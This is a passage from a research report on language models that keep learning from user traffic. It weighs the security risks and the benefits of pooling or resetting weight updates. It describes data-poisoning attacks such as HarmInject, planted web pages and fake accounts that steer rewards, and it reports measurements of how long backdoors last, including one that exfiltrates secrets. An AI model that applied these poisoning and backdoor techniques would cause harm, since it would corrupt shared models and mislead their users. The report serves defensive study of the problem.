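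The paper describes the attacker as a single user, but that user would have to cast a hundred or more votes to match the experiments. The training counted every vote equally, regardless of who cast it. If an operator clipped each user's total contribution, a hundred votes from one account would count about as much as one user's ordinary feedback, so the attacker would need many accounts to get the same effect.

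### Steering a pool with questions alone

In test-time reinforcement learning, users cannot write answers or vote, and the model's most common answer determines the reward. Khattar and colleagues found that harmful questions in the stream usually made the models refuse more often. Qwen2.5 0.5B, for example, complied with 41% of one set of harmful requests before training and 3% after. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so they easily form a majority, whereas harmful replies vary and rarely do.

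The direction of the change depended on what the model did most often before training. Qwen2.5 1.5B already complied with 82% of a different set of harmful requests, and training on similar requests raised this to 94%. An attacker who can only ask questions therefore tends to strengthen the model's existing behavior.

When the researchers added 50 ordinary requests to follow instructions to the maths questions, the training rewarded the models for following instructions, and all five became more willing to answer harmful requests as well. The attack success rate rose from 4% to 20% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 9% to 22% for Llama 3.2 1B. It rose by 2 to 11 points for the other three. In a real pool, honest customers could therefore weaken a model's refusals unintentionally.

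Khattar and colleagues also designed an attack, HarmInject, which puts a harmful request and a maths question in the same prompt and tells the model to answer both. The vote depends on the maths answer at the end of the reply, but training reinforces all the text of a winning reply, including the harmful part. After this training, Llama 3 8B complied with 45% of a set of harmful requests that it had almost always refused, and its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. When the researchers built the prompts from a different set of requests, the same model returned to its usual refusal rate.

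A simple filter gave rewards only when the most common answer was a number. This stopped plain harmful questions from affecting Qwen2.5 0.5B, but HarmInject prompts got past it because they end in a number.

These runs provide little evidence about dilution. Injected questions made up 37.5% of the mixed stream, or about three of the eight in an average step, and in the HarmInject runs every prompt came from the attacker. In a preliminary test, the researchers varied the injected share from 5% to 60% and found that the effect on safety grew with that share, though not consistently across models and attacks. In a pool of 1,000 equally active users, an attacker would need 50 accounts to supply even 5%.

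### How many accounts an attacker needs

None of these studies measured how many accounts an attacker could hold. The number depends on how easily people can open accounts, so a free service is more exposed than one that checks each customer's identity.

A large number of users can also make pooling look safer than it is, because only some of them influence any given answer. Cursor's simplified reward for Tab gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, so the average reward for showing a suggestion is positive if more than a quarter of the people who see it accept it. Suppose 30 honest programmers see an insecure suggestion for a rarely used library and all reject it. If 11 false accounts accepted it, the total reward would be 11 × 0.75 − 30 × 0.25 = 0.75, and training would make the suggestion more common. The service's millions of other users would make no difference.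 Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and there is no report of anyone attacking it this way.

A user's share can grow for other reasons too. In the service that Feng and colleagues built, the weight of a message in the update is proportional to e^s, where s is the model's average loss on the message's tokens. A message with an average loss of 6 would count about 20 times as much as one with a loss of 3. If a pool used this weighting and contained one message with a loss of 6 and 999 with a loss of 3, the first would supply about 2% of the total weight instead of 0.1%, though clipping would limit this.

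Each user's share of the pooled change also grows when the pool is smaller. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. In a pool of 50 employees, one compromised account could move the weights by up to 0.02ηC per step, 20 times as much as in a pool of 1,000.

An attacker may not need any accounts. If a popular web page contains the planted sentence about the painkiller, honest users bring it into the pool when they ask about headaches. In the invented service described earlier, the search tool returned such a page for one request in 200. If each user sends 20 requests a day, about 95 of every 1,000 users would get the page on a given day and contribute a gradient computed partly from it to the nightly update. The page would appear in only about one of each person's 20 requests, so its effect would be smaller than that of 95 dedicated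 attackers. But closing false accounts would not stop the attack, because all the accounts are real.

### What a shared model offers in return

Pooling changes across users lets a model learn from events that any one user rarely meets. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns a new error message. With 200,000 requests a day, the example service sees 20 such requests daily, while a customer who sends 20 requests a day would meet the error about once in 500 days. That customer's private adapter would probably never learn the answer. As the previous section described, Wang and colleagues found that even with only three simulated users, a shared model learned their preferences in fewer sessions than separate models did.

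The operator cannot fully separate this benefit from the risk. If the model learns to handle the error message from 20 honest examples a day, it can probably also learn a false remedy from 20 planted ones. Clipping and larger batches weaken the effect of both sets. To favour the honest examples, the operator needs other evidence of which ones to trust, such as whether the remedy fixed the problem.

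A shared model is also easier to supervise. Running 1,000 test requests on each of 10,000 private adapters would require 10 million answers, but one shared model needs only 1,000, and the operator can test it before release, as Cursor does. Gradual faults are easier to see too. Composer's declining rate of edits showed up across all its users, whereas a few missing edits a week in one person's adapter might look like chance. If something goes wrong, restoring one earlier copy protects everyone, including people who have not noticed the problem.

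How much testing helps depends on what the tests cover. After Hillel and colleagues planted false facts directly in the training data, Zephyr scored 62.9% on a short test of general knowledge, down from 63.2%. Souly and colleagues' backdoored Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the original on each of seven standard tests. A safety test alone could also mislead an operator. In most of Khattar and colleagues' runs with harmful questions in the stream, the models looked safer afterwards, despite the loss in maths described earlier.

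## How long injected content survives later updates

Ordinary use might remove a planted change even if the operator's tests miss it. Neural networks tend to lose earlier learning when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and a service that keeps its weight changes trains on new text all the time.

### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues measured this kind of forgetting by writing twenty invented facts, one at a time, into Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when the temperature drops below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the model's weights, so the changes accumulated without a reset. After the twentieth fact, they asked questions about the first nineteen. The questions did not contain the facts, so a correct answer had to come from the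 weights.

The researchers trained the model on each fact using either one sentence repeated in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples. The varied examples reworded the fact, asked and answered a question about it, described a consequence, or contrasted it with what people normally believe. A strict grader accepted only the exact conclusion that a question asked for. After training on the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts if it had trained on repeated sentences, and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

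This could mean that varied examples fix a fact more firmly in the weights. To check, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the weights, followed by ten others, and chose the kind of data separately for the first fact and the later ones. They did this for 24 first facts, with three training runs each. The table gives the strict accuracy on the first fact after the ten later ones were written.

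| Data for the first fact | Later facts as repeated sentences | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How long a fact lasted depended on what the model trained on afterwards. The data for the later facts made an average difference of 37.6 points, while the data for the first fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, 95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1).

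Part of the effect may come from the size of the updates, because training on one sentence 24 times moves the weights further than training on 24 different examples. The researchers did not control for this difference. They also tried a penalty that reduces the overlap between each new adapter and the earlier ones. Accuracy on the harder questions was almost unchanged, at 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it.

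A model can fail every question about a fact and still retain some trace of it, as the 69% median mentioned earlier shows. That median comes from 54 cases in which the model learned the fact as a repeated sentence. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained content from a fact the model learned later. The newer facts seem to have displaced the older ones in the answers without removing them from the weights.

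O'Neill and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because they measured the probability of only one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover a forgotten fact from the model. Some of the forgetting may also come from general damage. After training on twenty facts through varied examples, the model scored 62.3% on a 100-question test of maths, general knowledge and following instructions, down from 81.0%.

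### What this suggests about planted text

The facts in that study were harmless, so applying the results to injected content is an inference. If planted text behaves like an invented fact, how long it lasts depends mostly on what other people send afterwards, which its author can do little to control. An airline's assistant that mostly receives messages in the same few forms might stop repeating a planted claim fairly soon. A general assistant, whose users write about many subjects, is closer to the condition in which almost half of the earlier facts survived. Twenty updates is also a small number, equal to one day's messages for a user of the invented service.

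The model may answer normally when asked about a planted claim even though the claim is still much more probable than it was under the base weights. A second, weaker injection might then be enough to bring the claim back, although nobody seems to have tested this. An operator who knows the planted sentence can compare its log-probability under the current and base weights, which should be a more sensitive test than asking questions.

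When the training data was repetitive, recently learned content appeared in wrong answers to unrelated questions. An attacker who sends the same sentence many times might therefore affect answers on other subjects for a while, even if the effect fades after later updates.

### Measurements of planted behaviour

The first studies of how long planted behaviour lasts were in federated learning. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), one malicious update immediately raised a backdoor's accuracy to almost 100%, and the accuracy then declined gradually over the remaining 95 rounds. A backdoor that made an image classifier mislabel cars in front of a striped wall lasted longer than one that made it mislabel green cars. The paper's explanation is that green cars are more like the honest participants' images, so honest training is more likely to overwrite that backdoor.

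Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation at the level of single weights. If the attacker changes a weight that honest participants also use, each later round is another chance for one of their updates to push it back. Later work looked for backdoors that resist this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Traditional Threats* that, on a set of traffic-sign images, their attack's success rate 120 rounds after the attack was more than 50% above the baseline's.

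Language models show the same decline, but it is less regular. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models with the English-to-German backdoor and continued training them on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. With one way of mixing, the backdoor weakened faster at first than with another, but was the stronger of the two after about 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three ways of mixing and drew no general rule. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

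The most detailed recent measurements come from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three coding models that made each one send a file of secrets to an outsider when it met a certain comment in the code. They then trained each model on ordinary programming work for 3,000 updates, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving programming tasks. They tested the backdoor on 100 examples at each stage.

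| Model | After planting | After 3,000 ordinary updates | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Ordinary training removed most of the planted behaviour, but not all of it. In the 7-billion-weight model, the rate of the behaviour fell from 100% to 20% over the first 3,000 updates, a half-life of about 1,300 updates. If that decay had continued, another 3,100 updates would have brought the rate down to about 4%, but when Zhan and colleagues ran those updates on the same data, it was still 17%. Starting from a model saved near the end of that run, they trained for another 3,100 updates on programming work that the model had not seen before, and the rate fell to 2%. The new data came from failed attempts and the original data from successful ones, so it is uncertain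 whether novelty caused the larger drop.

The reinforcement learning probably had little chance of removing the backdoor, because it ran for only 150 steps at a hundredth of the earlier training's learning rate. In a second test, with the comment placed as early as possible, the 30-billion-weight model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during the reinforcement learning. That is six more successes in 100 examples, which may be chance.

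At one update per message, a user who sends 20 messages a day would take 150 days to reach 3,000 updates. That is only a rough guide to how long planted text would last in a user's adapter. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoor into the whole model over 1,000 updates, so it was probably much stronger than anything one web page could plant. But each of their ordinary updates used eight long records of programming work, and probably overwrote more than a single chat message would.

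Planted behaviour does not always fade that much. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights still worked after the model trained for three passes on poisoned data and then three on new clean data. An attacker can also make a backdoor survive later updates much better by preparing the model in advance. When Zhan and colleagues did this to the 7-billion-weight model before the ordinary training, the backdoor's success rate after the 3,000 updates was 74%, compared with 20% without the preparation. That attacker had control of the whole model before release, which a user who only sends messages does not have.

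### Better memory also preserves the attack

Operators who keep weight changes want the model to remember, so they have a reason to prevent forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests one way to do this in models that store each weight in 4 bits. Each weight takes one of 16 levels, and each level stands for a small range of values. The method writes new knowledge only as shifts within that range, so rounding the weights again reproduces the released file exactly.

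In one experiment, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights was trained on six groups of 500 facts, one group after another. By the end, it recalled 19.3% of what it had first learned from group one. With replay, where half of the training material for each new group came from earlier groups, it recalled 84.8%. Averaged over all 3,000 facts, recall was 31.0% with replay and 12.6% without it. Training on all the facts at once gave 61.2%.

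The model learned less as the sequence went on, but replay was not the main reason. Without replay, it recalled 54.8% of the first group of facts immediately after training on them and 18.2% of the sixth. With replay, it recalled 54.8% and 18.5%. Replay reduced recall of new facts most in the second group, from 45.8% to 38.1%, but by the fourth group the model with replay was learning slightly more. In an 8-billion-weight model with replay, new learning also fell by about half over six groups. An injection late in such a sequence might therefore leave a weaker trace than an early one, although Liu and colleagues did not test injected content.

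Replay would probably preserve a planted sentence too. If one of the first 500 sentences was planted, the model would train on it again about twelve times while learning the second group, and about twice while learning the sixth. Any method that protects everything the model has learned is likely to protect planted content as well.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict directly in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They took a model that judged whether sentences were positive or negative and planted a backdoor designed to survive further training. They then trained the model on clean examples of the same task, followed by programming and maths. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after the final stage, which they ran in three ways.

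| Training on programming and maths | Accuracy on the original task | Success of the backdoor | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 81% | 67% | 46% |
| With clean examples of the original task mixed in | 88% | 100% | 46% |
| With some weights frozen | 95% | 100% | 10% |

Both methods that preserved the original skill also preserved the backdoor. The replayed examples contained no poison, so filtering the replay data would not have helped. The attacker had chosen the trigger so that training on the original task would also reinforce the backdoor.

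Simpler backdoors in the same study were an exception to this conflict. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a backdoor triggered by rare words fell from 46% to zero after the first round of clean training and stayed there through programming and maths with replay, while accuracy on the original task was 96%. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the backdoor fell from 87% to 4% and then to 2%, with accuracy at 93%. In these two models, the operator would have kept the useful skill and lost the planted one. A model with 0.5 billion weights still showed the backdoor 70% of the time after the first round.

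How long planted behaviour lasts also depends on the method used to preserve earlier knowledge. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024), which mostly studies image classifiers, found that the neurons a network relies on for earlier tasks changed by 0.05 on average during later tasks, compared with 0.36 for neurons chosen at random. Planted behaviour that depends on those stable neurons lasts longer. The paper also found that replay-based methods change the weights more than other methods do, so later training can more easily overwrite planted behaviour.

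An operator can therefore reduce the conflict by replaying only material that somebody has checked. Replay preserves the useful part of that material, while planted text outside it tends to fade without replay. Honest material that nobody has checked also fades, including most of what makes one user's adapter personal. The results for the durable backdoor show that this policy can still fail against an attacker who had access to the model before release. Such an attack would probably be much harder for a chat user who can only send text.

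### Restoring a snapshot and replaying the log

When ordinary forgetting is too slow or uncertain, the operator can restore the weights saved before the injection and repeat the later updates from a log of the training data, leaving out the injected content.

Suppose a service saves a snapshot every 50,000 updates. A message at update 612,000 contains the planted page about the painkiller, and the operator discovers it just after update 1,000,000. All eight snapshots from 650,000 to 1,000,000 contain the injection, so the operator restores the one from update 600,000 and repeats the 400,000 updates after it, except the bad one.

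If the invented service receives 200,000 requests a day and updates its pooled weights on each one, those updates represent two days of traffic. New requests keep arriving during the repair. If the server can replay ten updates a second, or 864,000 a day, the backlog shrinks by 664,000 a day and the replay catches up after about 14.5 hours. Until then, the service can answer from the snapshot at 600,000, which lacks what the model learned in the last two days. Replay cannot correct the roughly 388,000 answers that the service gave after the injection.

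More frequent snapshots would barely reduce this work. With a snapshot every 10,000 updates, the operator could start from 610,000 and save only 10,000 of the 400,000 updates. Finding the planted page a day earlier would save half of the 400,000. The operator should keep enough snapshots to cover the longest plausible delay before discovery. If the service had kept only its latest five, all of them would contain the injection, and the operator would have to restart from the base weights and repeat almost a million updates.

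Replay works only if each snapshot includes the optimizer's averages as well as the weights, and the log records the order of the updates and their settings. The operator also has to find every copy of the planted page. If another user pasted it at update 580,000, the snapshot at 600,000 is not clean either. The log has to keep everyone's messages for as long as an attack might go unnoticed. If a user has deleted their messages in the meantime, the replay has to leave those messages out.

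The method of Liu and colleagues allows a simpler kind of removal, because it stores the weight changes in a separate file and subtracting them restores the released weights exactly. But this removes everything the model has learned since release, as deleting one user's adapter does. The operator cannot subtract just the planted item, because every later update started from weights that the item had already changed. The method also has to round the weights into a new file periodically to make room for more learning, and in the 8-billion-weight model each rounding changed about a third of the 4-bit codes. After that, subtraction restores only the weights in the new file, so an operator who wants to go further back needs to keep the old one.

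### Why later items may also be tainted

As with conversation logs, leaving out the planted message may not be enough, because the log may also contain the changed model's answers and users' messages that those answers influenced. For example, if a user asked about headaches after update 612,000 and the model recommended the planted brand, the user may have replied that the brand worked well. The replay would then train the clean model on a sincere message that exists only because of the attack.

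| Item in the log after the injection | How the injection could have affected it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A document from outside the service | Only if it copies the planted page or the model's answers | Search for copies, then replay it |
| A user's first message in a session | Through an earlier answer that the user remembers | Replay it unless it concerns the planted subject |
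| A user's later message in the session | The user may repeat or react to the model's advice | Check it if it concerns the planted subject |
| The model's own answer | The changed weights produced it | Leave it out, or generate a new answer with the clean model |
| A vote on an answer | The user judged text from the changed weights | Leave it out |

How much data the operator has to drop or regenerate depends on how strict they want to be. If one message in 200 concerns headaches, the operator could drop just those items, about 1,940 of the 388,000 later ones. That assumes the planted page changed only what the model wrote about headaches. An operator who doubts this has to leave out or regenerate everything the model wrote after update 612,000, which could be most of the data in a system that trains on its own answers.

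Some training methods pass on the influence of injected content even when each new item is harmless. O'Neill and colleagues also trained their model by distillation, in which it learns to imitate the answers of a teacher, a second copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt. In their main comparison, the teacher was the current model, including all earlier updates, so a planted update could have affected the teacher's answers about every later fact. In a separate experiment, they always used the original model as the teacher, which prevents earlier updates from influencing the training answers and makes the log safer to replay.

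A service that learns from votes may not be able to replay them after restoring an older snapshot. Cursor's Tab model, for example, can learn only from reactions to its current version's suggestions, and the logged votes are reactions to suggestions from the versions being replaced. Cursor could restore the snapshot, but the model would have to relearn anything it had learned since then from new votes.

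## What performance is lost by resetting, and what by not resetting

An operator who resets the weights after every episode never has to restore a snapshot or search a log, but the model also loses what it learned from honest text. That loss matters little when the next task is unrelated, as when one person uploads a novel and the next uploads a tax form. But an agent that works on the same company database every day might benefit from what it learned the day before.

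### A hundred unrelated books

Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, compared the two policies on small models of 150 million to 1 billion weights. They trained the models on web pages and then fine-tuned them on books published before 1919. In the test, a model processed 100 other books from the same collection one after another, 11.8 million tokens in all, taking gradient steps as it went. One run kept its weight changes across all the books, and another reset to the starting weights at the beginning of each book.

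| What happened to the weights | Average loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed throughout | 2.26 | 26.73 million |
| Updated, never reset | 2.23 | 26.38 million |
| Updated, reset at each book | 2.20 | 26.20 million |

These losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms. A drop of 0.03 nats means the model gave the actual next token a probability about 3% higher on average. The total for the run with resets works out to about 2.22 per token, not 2.20, so the published averages probably overstate its lead a little. Based on the totals, the run that kept its changes improved about two-thirds as much as the run with resets.

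Keeping the changes hurt most at the start of a new book, where the continuously updated model often predicted worse than the fixed one. Rannen-Triki and colleagues suggest that it had specialised in the earlier books. If a cookery book follows a sea story, for example, the weights still give extra probability to the captain's name and to words such as "rigging", which leaves less for words such as "simmer". The model has to undo the old changes as well as learn the new book, while a model that has just reset only has to learn. Learning alone takes a while, since the adapting models often needed a few thousand tokens to gain a clear lead over the fixed one.

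The result may depend on the starting weights. These already suited old books, so the 100 books shared little that the model still needed to learn. If the model had trained only on web pages, keeping weight changes from one book to the next might have taught it period spelling and style, and each reset would have erased that. Rannen-Triki and colleagues found that adaptation helped more when the model had not been fine-tuned, but they compared resets with continuous updates only when starting from fine-tuned weights.

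The experimenters also knew where each book began. A chat service has a record of when a session ends but not of when a user changes the subject during one, and the paper lists automatic detection of good reset points as an open problem. When boundaries are clear and documents are unrelated, though, resetting improves predictions as well as limiting an attacker.

### What adapted weights keep from a document

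Lower loss on a document does not mean that the weights have stored its contents. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested this on current open models that had not been specially prepared for test-time updates. Each model could attend only to the latest 2K tokens. After every 128 tokens of a book, it took one gradient step on part of the MLP layers in the last quarter of its blocks, and its weights were reset at the end of the document.

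The updates lowered the loss of three models with ordinary attention by 5% to 8% on books of 32K tokens. Qwen3-1.7B improved on all 98 books. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, improved by less than 1%. These two replace ordinary attention in three of every four blocks with a version that keeps a running numerical summary of the text and adjusts it at every token. Saka attributes the smaller gains to this summary already providing most of what a gradient step would add. If so, resetting such models loses less performance, at least with this simple method.

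Saka then asked questions about long documents under three conditions. In the first two, the fixed model could use either the whole document or only its last 2K tokens. In the third, the model trained on the whole document and then answered from the last 2K tokens with its adapted weights. RULER and BABILong test whether a model can find facts in a long text, and the court task asks for the subject of a US Supreme Court opinion.

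| Model and task | Whole document | Last 2K tokens | Last 2K tokens, adapted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RULER (4K tokens) | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER (16K tokens) | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BABILong (16K tokens) | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RULER (4K tokens) | 87% | 40% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, BABILong (16K tokens) | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, court opinions | 65% | 40% | 40% |

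The adapted weights recovered none of the accuracy lost by shortening the window. On another test, LongBench-v2, they seemed to recover five points with 60 questions, but the gain shrank to 1.3 points with 149. The results for Qwen3-4B are more informative, because the updates lowered that model's loss on books by 8%, while the larger model hardly adapted. The weights probably learned vocabulary and style. End-to-End Test-Time Training, which does prepare the model for updates, did little better at recalling an isolated pass-key, so preparation does not guarantee recall.

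Repeated training can force a fact into the weights, but recall can drop sharply when the question format changes. Saka trained Qwen3.8-27B on 100 facts, 20 times each, as plain questions and answers. When the test questions were reworded but kept the same plain layout, the model answered 78% correctly, compared with 53% when it was given the fact in its prompt instead. In an ordinary chat format, the trained model answered only 30% correctly, compared with 80% with the fact in the prompt. Results in a chat service would probably resemble the second pair.

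### The damage that builds up without resets

Training facts into the weights one after another also harmed the model's other abilities. After Qwen3-4B had trained on 30 facts without a reset, it answered 23% of reworded questions about them, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. About 24 of those 38 points were lost because the model left out the marker that the strict grader needs to find the result, which happened in 94 of 200 answers. With a more lenient grader, the score still fell from 86% to 72%. At a fifth of the learning rate, the model stored less than half as much and still lost 36 points on the strict grader.

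The score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge rose only slightly, from 71.5% to 72.2%. An operator who checked an accumulated adapter only with multiple-choice questions would therefore miss the damage. The experiment by O'Neill and colleagues also found damage, since a model's score on a mixed test fell after it learned twenty facts.

Training on thirty facts for 20 passes each takes about 600 gradient steps if each pass is one step, which is as many updates as one user of the invented service gets in a month. Ordinary messages vary more than one sentence repeated 20 times, so a month of chat would probably do less harm than Saka's session. Image models that adapt over very long streams can collapse and fail completely. The next section covers how resets prevent this.

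### Gains that a reset does not remove

Some benefits of test-time training come during the episode, so resetting afterwards doesn't lose them. For example, agents on long tasks often start to repeat actions that have already failed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, tried to prevent this with agentic test-time training, which updates a LoRA adapter after every five steps of the task and discards it at the end.

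The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of 140 household tasks with at most 50 actions each, and 150 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix. Qwen3.5-9B completed 55.7% of the household tasks with weight updates and 50.7% without. Gemma-3-12B rose from 22.4% to 26.7%. On the software tasks, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 35.6% to 38.4% and Qwen3.5-27B from 57.8% to 62.7%. The household figures use the kind of training text that worked best for each model, chosen after the results were known, so an operator can expect slightly smaller gains.

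In this setting, storing information in the weights worked better than putting it in the prompt. One kind of training text was a short progress note that the base model wrote about the task so far. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on the note, it completed 54.3% of the household tasks. When the same note went into its prompt instead, it completed 49.3%, slightly fewer than with no note at all. Wang and colleagues suggest that the notes take up space in the prompt and compete with the growing record of the task.

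The updates can also make a stuck agent worse, because it trains on text that it helped to produce. If the agent keeps opening the same empty cupboard, each update makes opening it more probable. Wang and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of repeated text in the loss. For each token, the program counts how often the three-token sequences around it have appeared in earlier updates. If the highest count is f, the token's weight is

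w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

Under one rule, new text counts in full, and text that has appeared three times before counts a quarter as much. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on its own reasoning and actions, its success rate was 53.1% without this rule and 55.7% with it. The rule also kept the weights closer to the base model. In failed episodes, the adapted model's predictions moved far from the original ones without the rule, and much less with it.

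The rule might also weaken some attacks, although Wang and colleagues did not test any. If a planted sentence appears once in each of 20 updates, its weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/20, so the 20 repetitions count as about 3.6. An attacker who reworded the sentence each time would avoid most of this reduction.

These experiments reset the adapter after every task, so they cannot show whether keeping it would help. Even with the resets, updating the adapter produced a gain of three to five points. The updates also added computing time, with 140 household tasks taking 28.3 minutes with updates and 14.6 minutes without.

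### Knowledge of an environment

Keeping weight changes could still bring three benefits that a reset removes: knowledge of an environment, skill at a kind of work, and adaptation to one person's style. The most careful evidence concerns an agent that returns to the same environment. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments and repeated each sequence of tasks in five random orders. The agent repaired faults in the Python library xarray, managed files through simulated apps, measured temperatures in a simulated laboratory, and corrected queries to a financial database.

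The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored them before the agent learned from them. It then learned by storing past attempts as text to read before later tasks, by training a LoRA adapter that persisted from task to task, or by doing both. The stored text was limited to about 76K tokens. The main training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes attempts with above-average results more probable. The table gives the share of scored attempts that succeeded. For stored text, it uses the policy with the highest average, which kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out and then added no more.

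| Environment | Neither | Weight updates only | Stored attempts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (22 tasks) | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File management (21 tasks) | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory (22 tasks) | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Financial database (44 tasks) | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

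The table also gives an estimate of how much a reset would lower the score. The agent makes its scored attempts before it trains on the current task, so an agent whose weights reset after every task would score about the same as one with fixed weights. Without stored attempts, resetting the weights would lower the average by 8.2 points, from 37.0% to 28.8%. If the operator keeps the stored attempts, the reset would lower it by about 2.2 points, from 51.6% to 49.4%.

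The 2.2-point gain from adding weight updates is uncertain. The updates raised the average by 0.4 to 6.7 points in four of the five task orders and lowered it slightly in the fifth. With three other ways of choosing which attempts to store, they added 1.1 to 6.3 points. In file management, the updates reduced the score of the best text policy. In the database environment, weight updates alone did as well as stored text. That environment had twice as many tasks as the others, so longer use may favour weight updates, but Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test streams of hundreds of tasks.

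The benefit also depended on the training method. SDPO trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or feedback on the failed one. Without stored text, SDPO lowered average success from 28.8% to 27.1%, and success in file management from 57.7% to 44.8%. Resetting the weights would have worked better than keeping those changes. SDPO received more attempts than GRPO but took fewer training steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

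The stored text didn't have to cover many tasks to help. In the software environment, 76K tokens held only about six past tasks under one policy and three under another, and the policy with three raised success from 13.4% to 35.6%. A few stored attempts are also easier to inspect than an adapter, although they can carry planted content into later sessions. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a finding from *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), another test of agents in persistent environments, that replaying the raw history can beat purpose-built memory systems.

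Text and weights seem to store different things. With stored attempts, the agent looked up documentation less often and finished sooner, probably because it already knew the environment. But it also skipped useful checks, and in the database environment it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running anything first. When the researchers also trained the weights with GRPO, the agent went back to trying queries before submitting. In the other environments, it checked its results more often while still needing fewer lookups. These are correlations, and Mirtaheri and colleagues do not claim that the extra checks caused the higher scores.

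To separate the effects of the adapter and the text, the researchers removed one at a time from finished agents that had used both, then tested the agents on tasks they had already seen. In one software comparison, the success rate was 43.8% with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the text alone. In file management, the adapter alone did worse than the base model, while the text alone kept most of the gain. Some of the success may be memorisation of those tasks, and the test covered only one task order.

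Both weight changes and stored text can hurt performance when the agent moves to a new environment. Attempts stored in any of the other three environments lowered success in file management but raised it in software repairs. Resetting the weights between environments but keeping the old text would therefore not return the agent to its original performance.

### Skill

The case for weight changes is stronger when the model needs to change a habit. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that trains one adapter on an agent's work while the agent is in use. The adapter was never reset during a sequence of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, Qwen3-8B had to obey several rules set by the operator while another model, playing the user, tried to persuade it to break them. The second model adjusted its messages as Qwen3-8B improved.

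Without training, the model followed the rules in 27.2% of cases. The researchers divided the scenarios into five groups of 20 and tested a saved copy of the model after each group. The table covers three training methods, plus a version that kept the weights fixed and put examples from earlier scenarios into the prompt.

| Method | Groups not yet seen | All groups, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% |
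| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The column for unseen groups is the better guide to what accumulation adds, because the final score includes scenarios that the model had trained on. On unseen groups, SDPO still reached more than twice the rate achieved by putting examples in the prompt. It also lost less of its earlier performance as training continued, 4.2 points compared with 8.9. Resetting after every scenario would have kept the model near 27.2%.

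This is almost the reverse of the result from the four environments, where text helped most and SDPO did little or did harm. Resisting persuasion may depend more on habit than on facts. A list of past conversations gives the model examples to consult, but may not help it resist pressure in a new one. The two studies also differ in model, feedback and training settings, and CLaaS covers only one kind of task, so it is uncertain which difference explains the opposite results.

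The training signal also matters for security. In CLaaS, a program sets the reward by checking whether the reply followed the rules, so hostile messages can change the weights only through that reward. Keeping weight changes made the model harder to manipulate. In the chat service that Feng and colleagues study, the model learns to predict the attacker's words, and keeping weight changes made it easier to manipulate. CLaaS would lose its advantage if an attacker could fool the checking program.

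Few services can learn skills this way, because it requires a reliable verdict on each answer. Services also usually get only one try. Fallah and colleagues did not use GRPO because it compares several attempts at the same situation, and a live agent cannot send the same customer 16 different emails. The gains from GRPO in the four environments may therefore be hard to reproduce in ordinary use. CLaaS compensates by training on each attempt several times. With REINFORCE++, reusing attempts for up to 25 updates improved performance, but training became unstable at 50.

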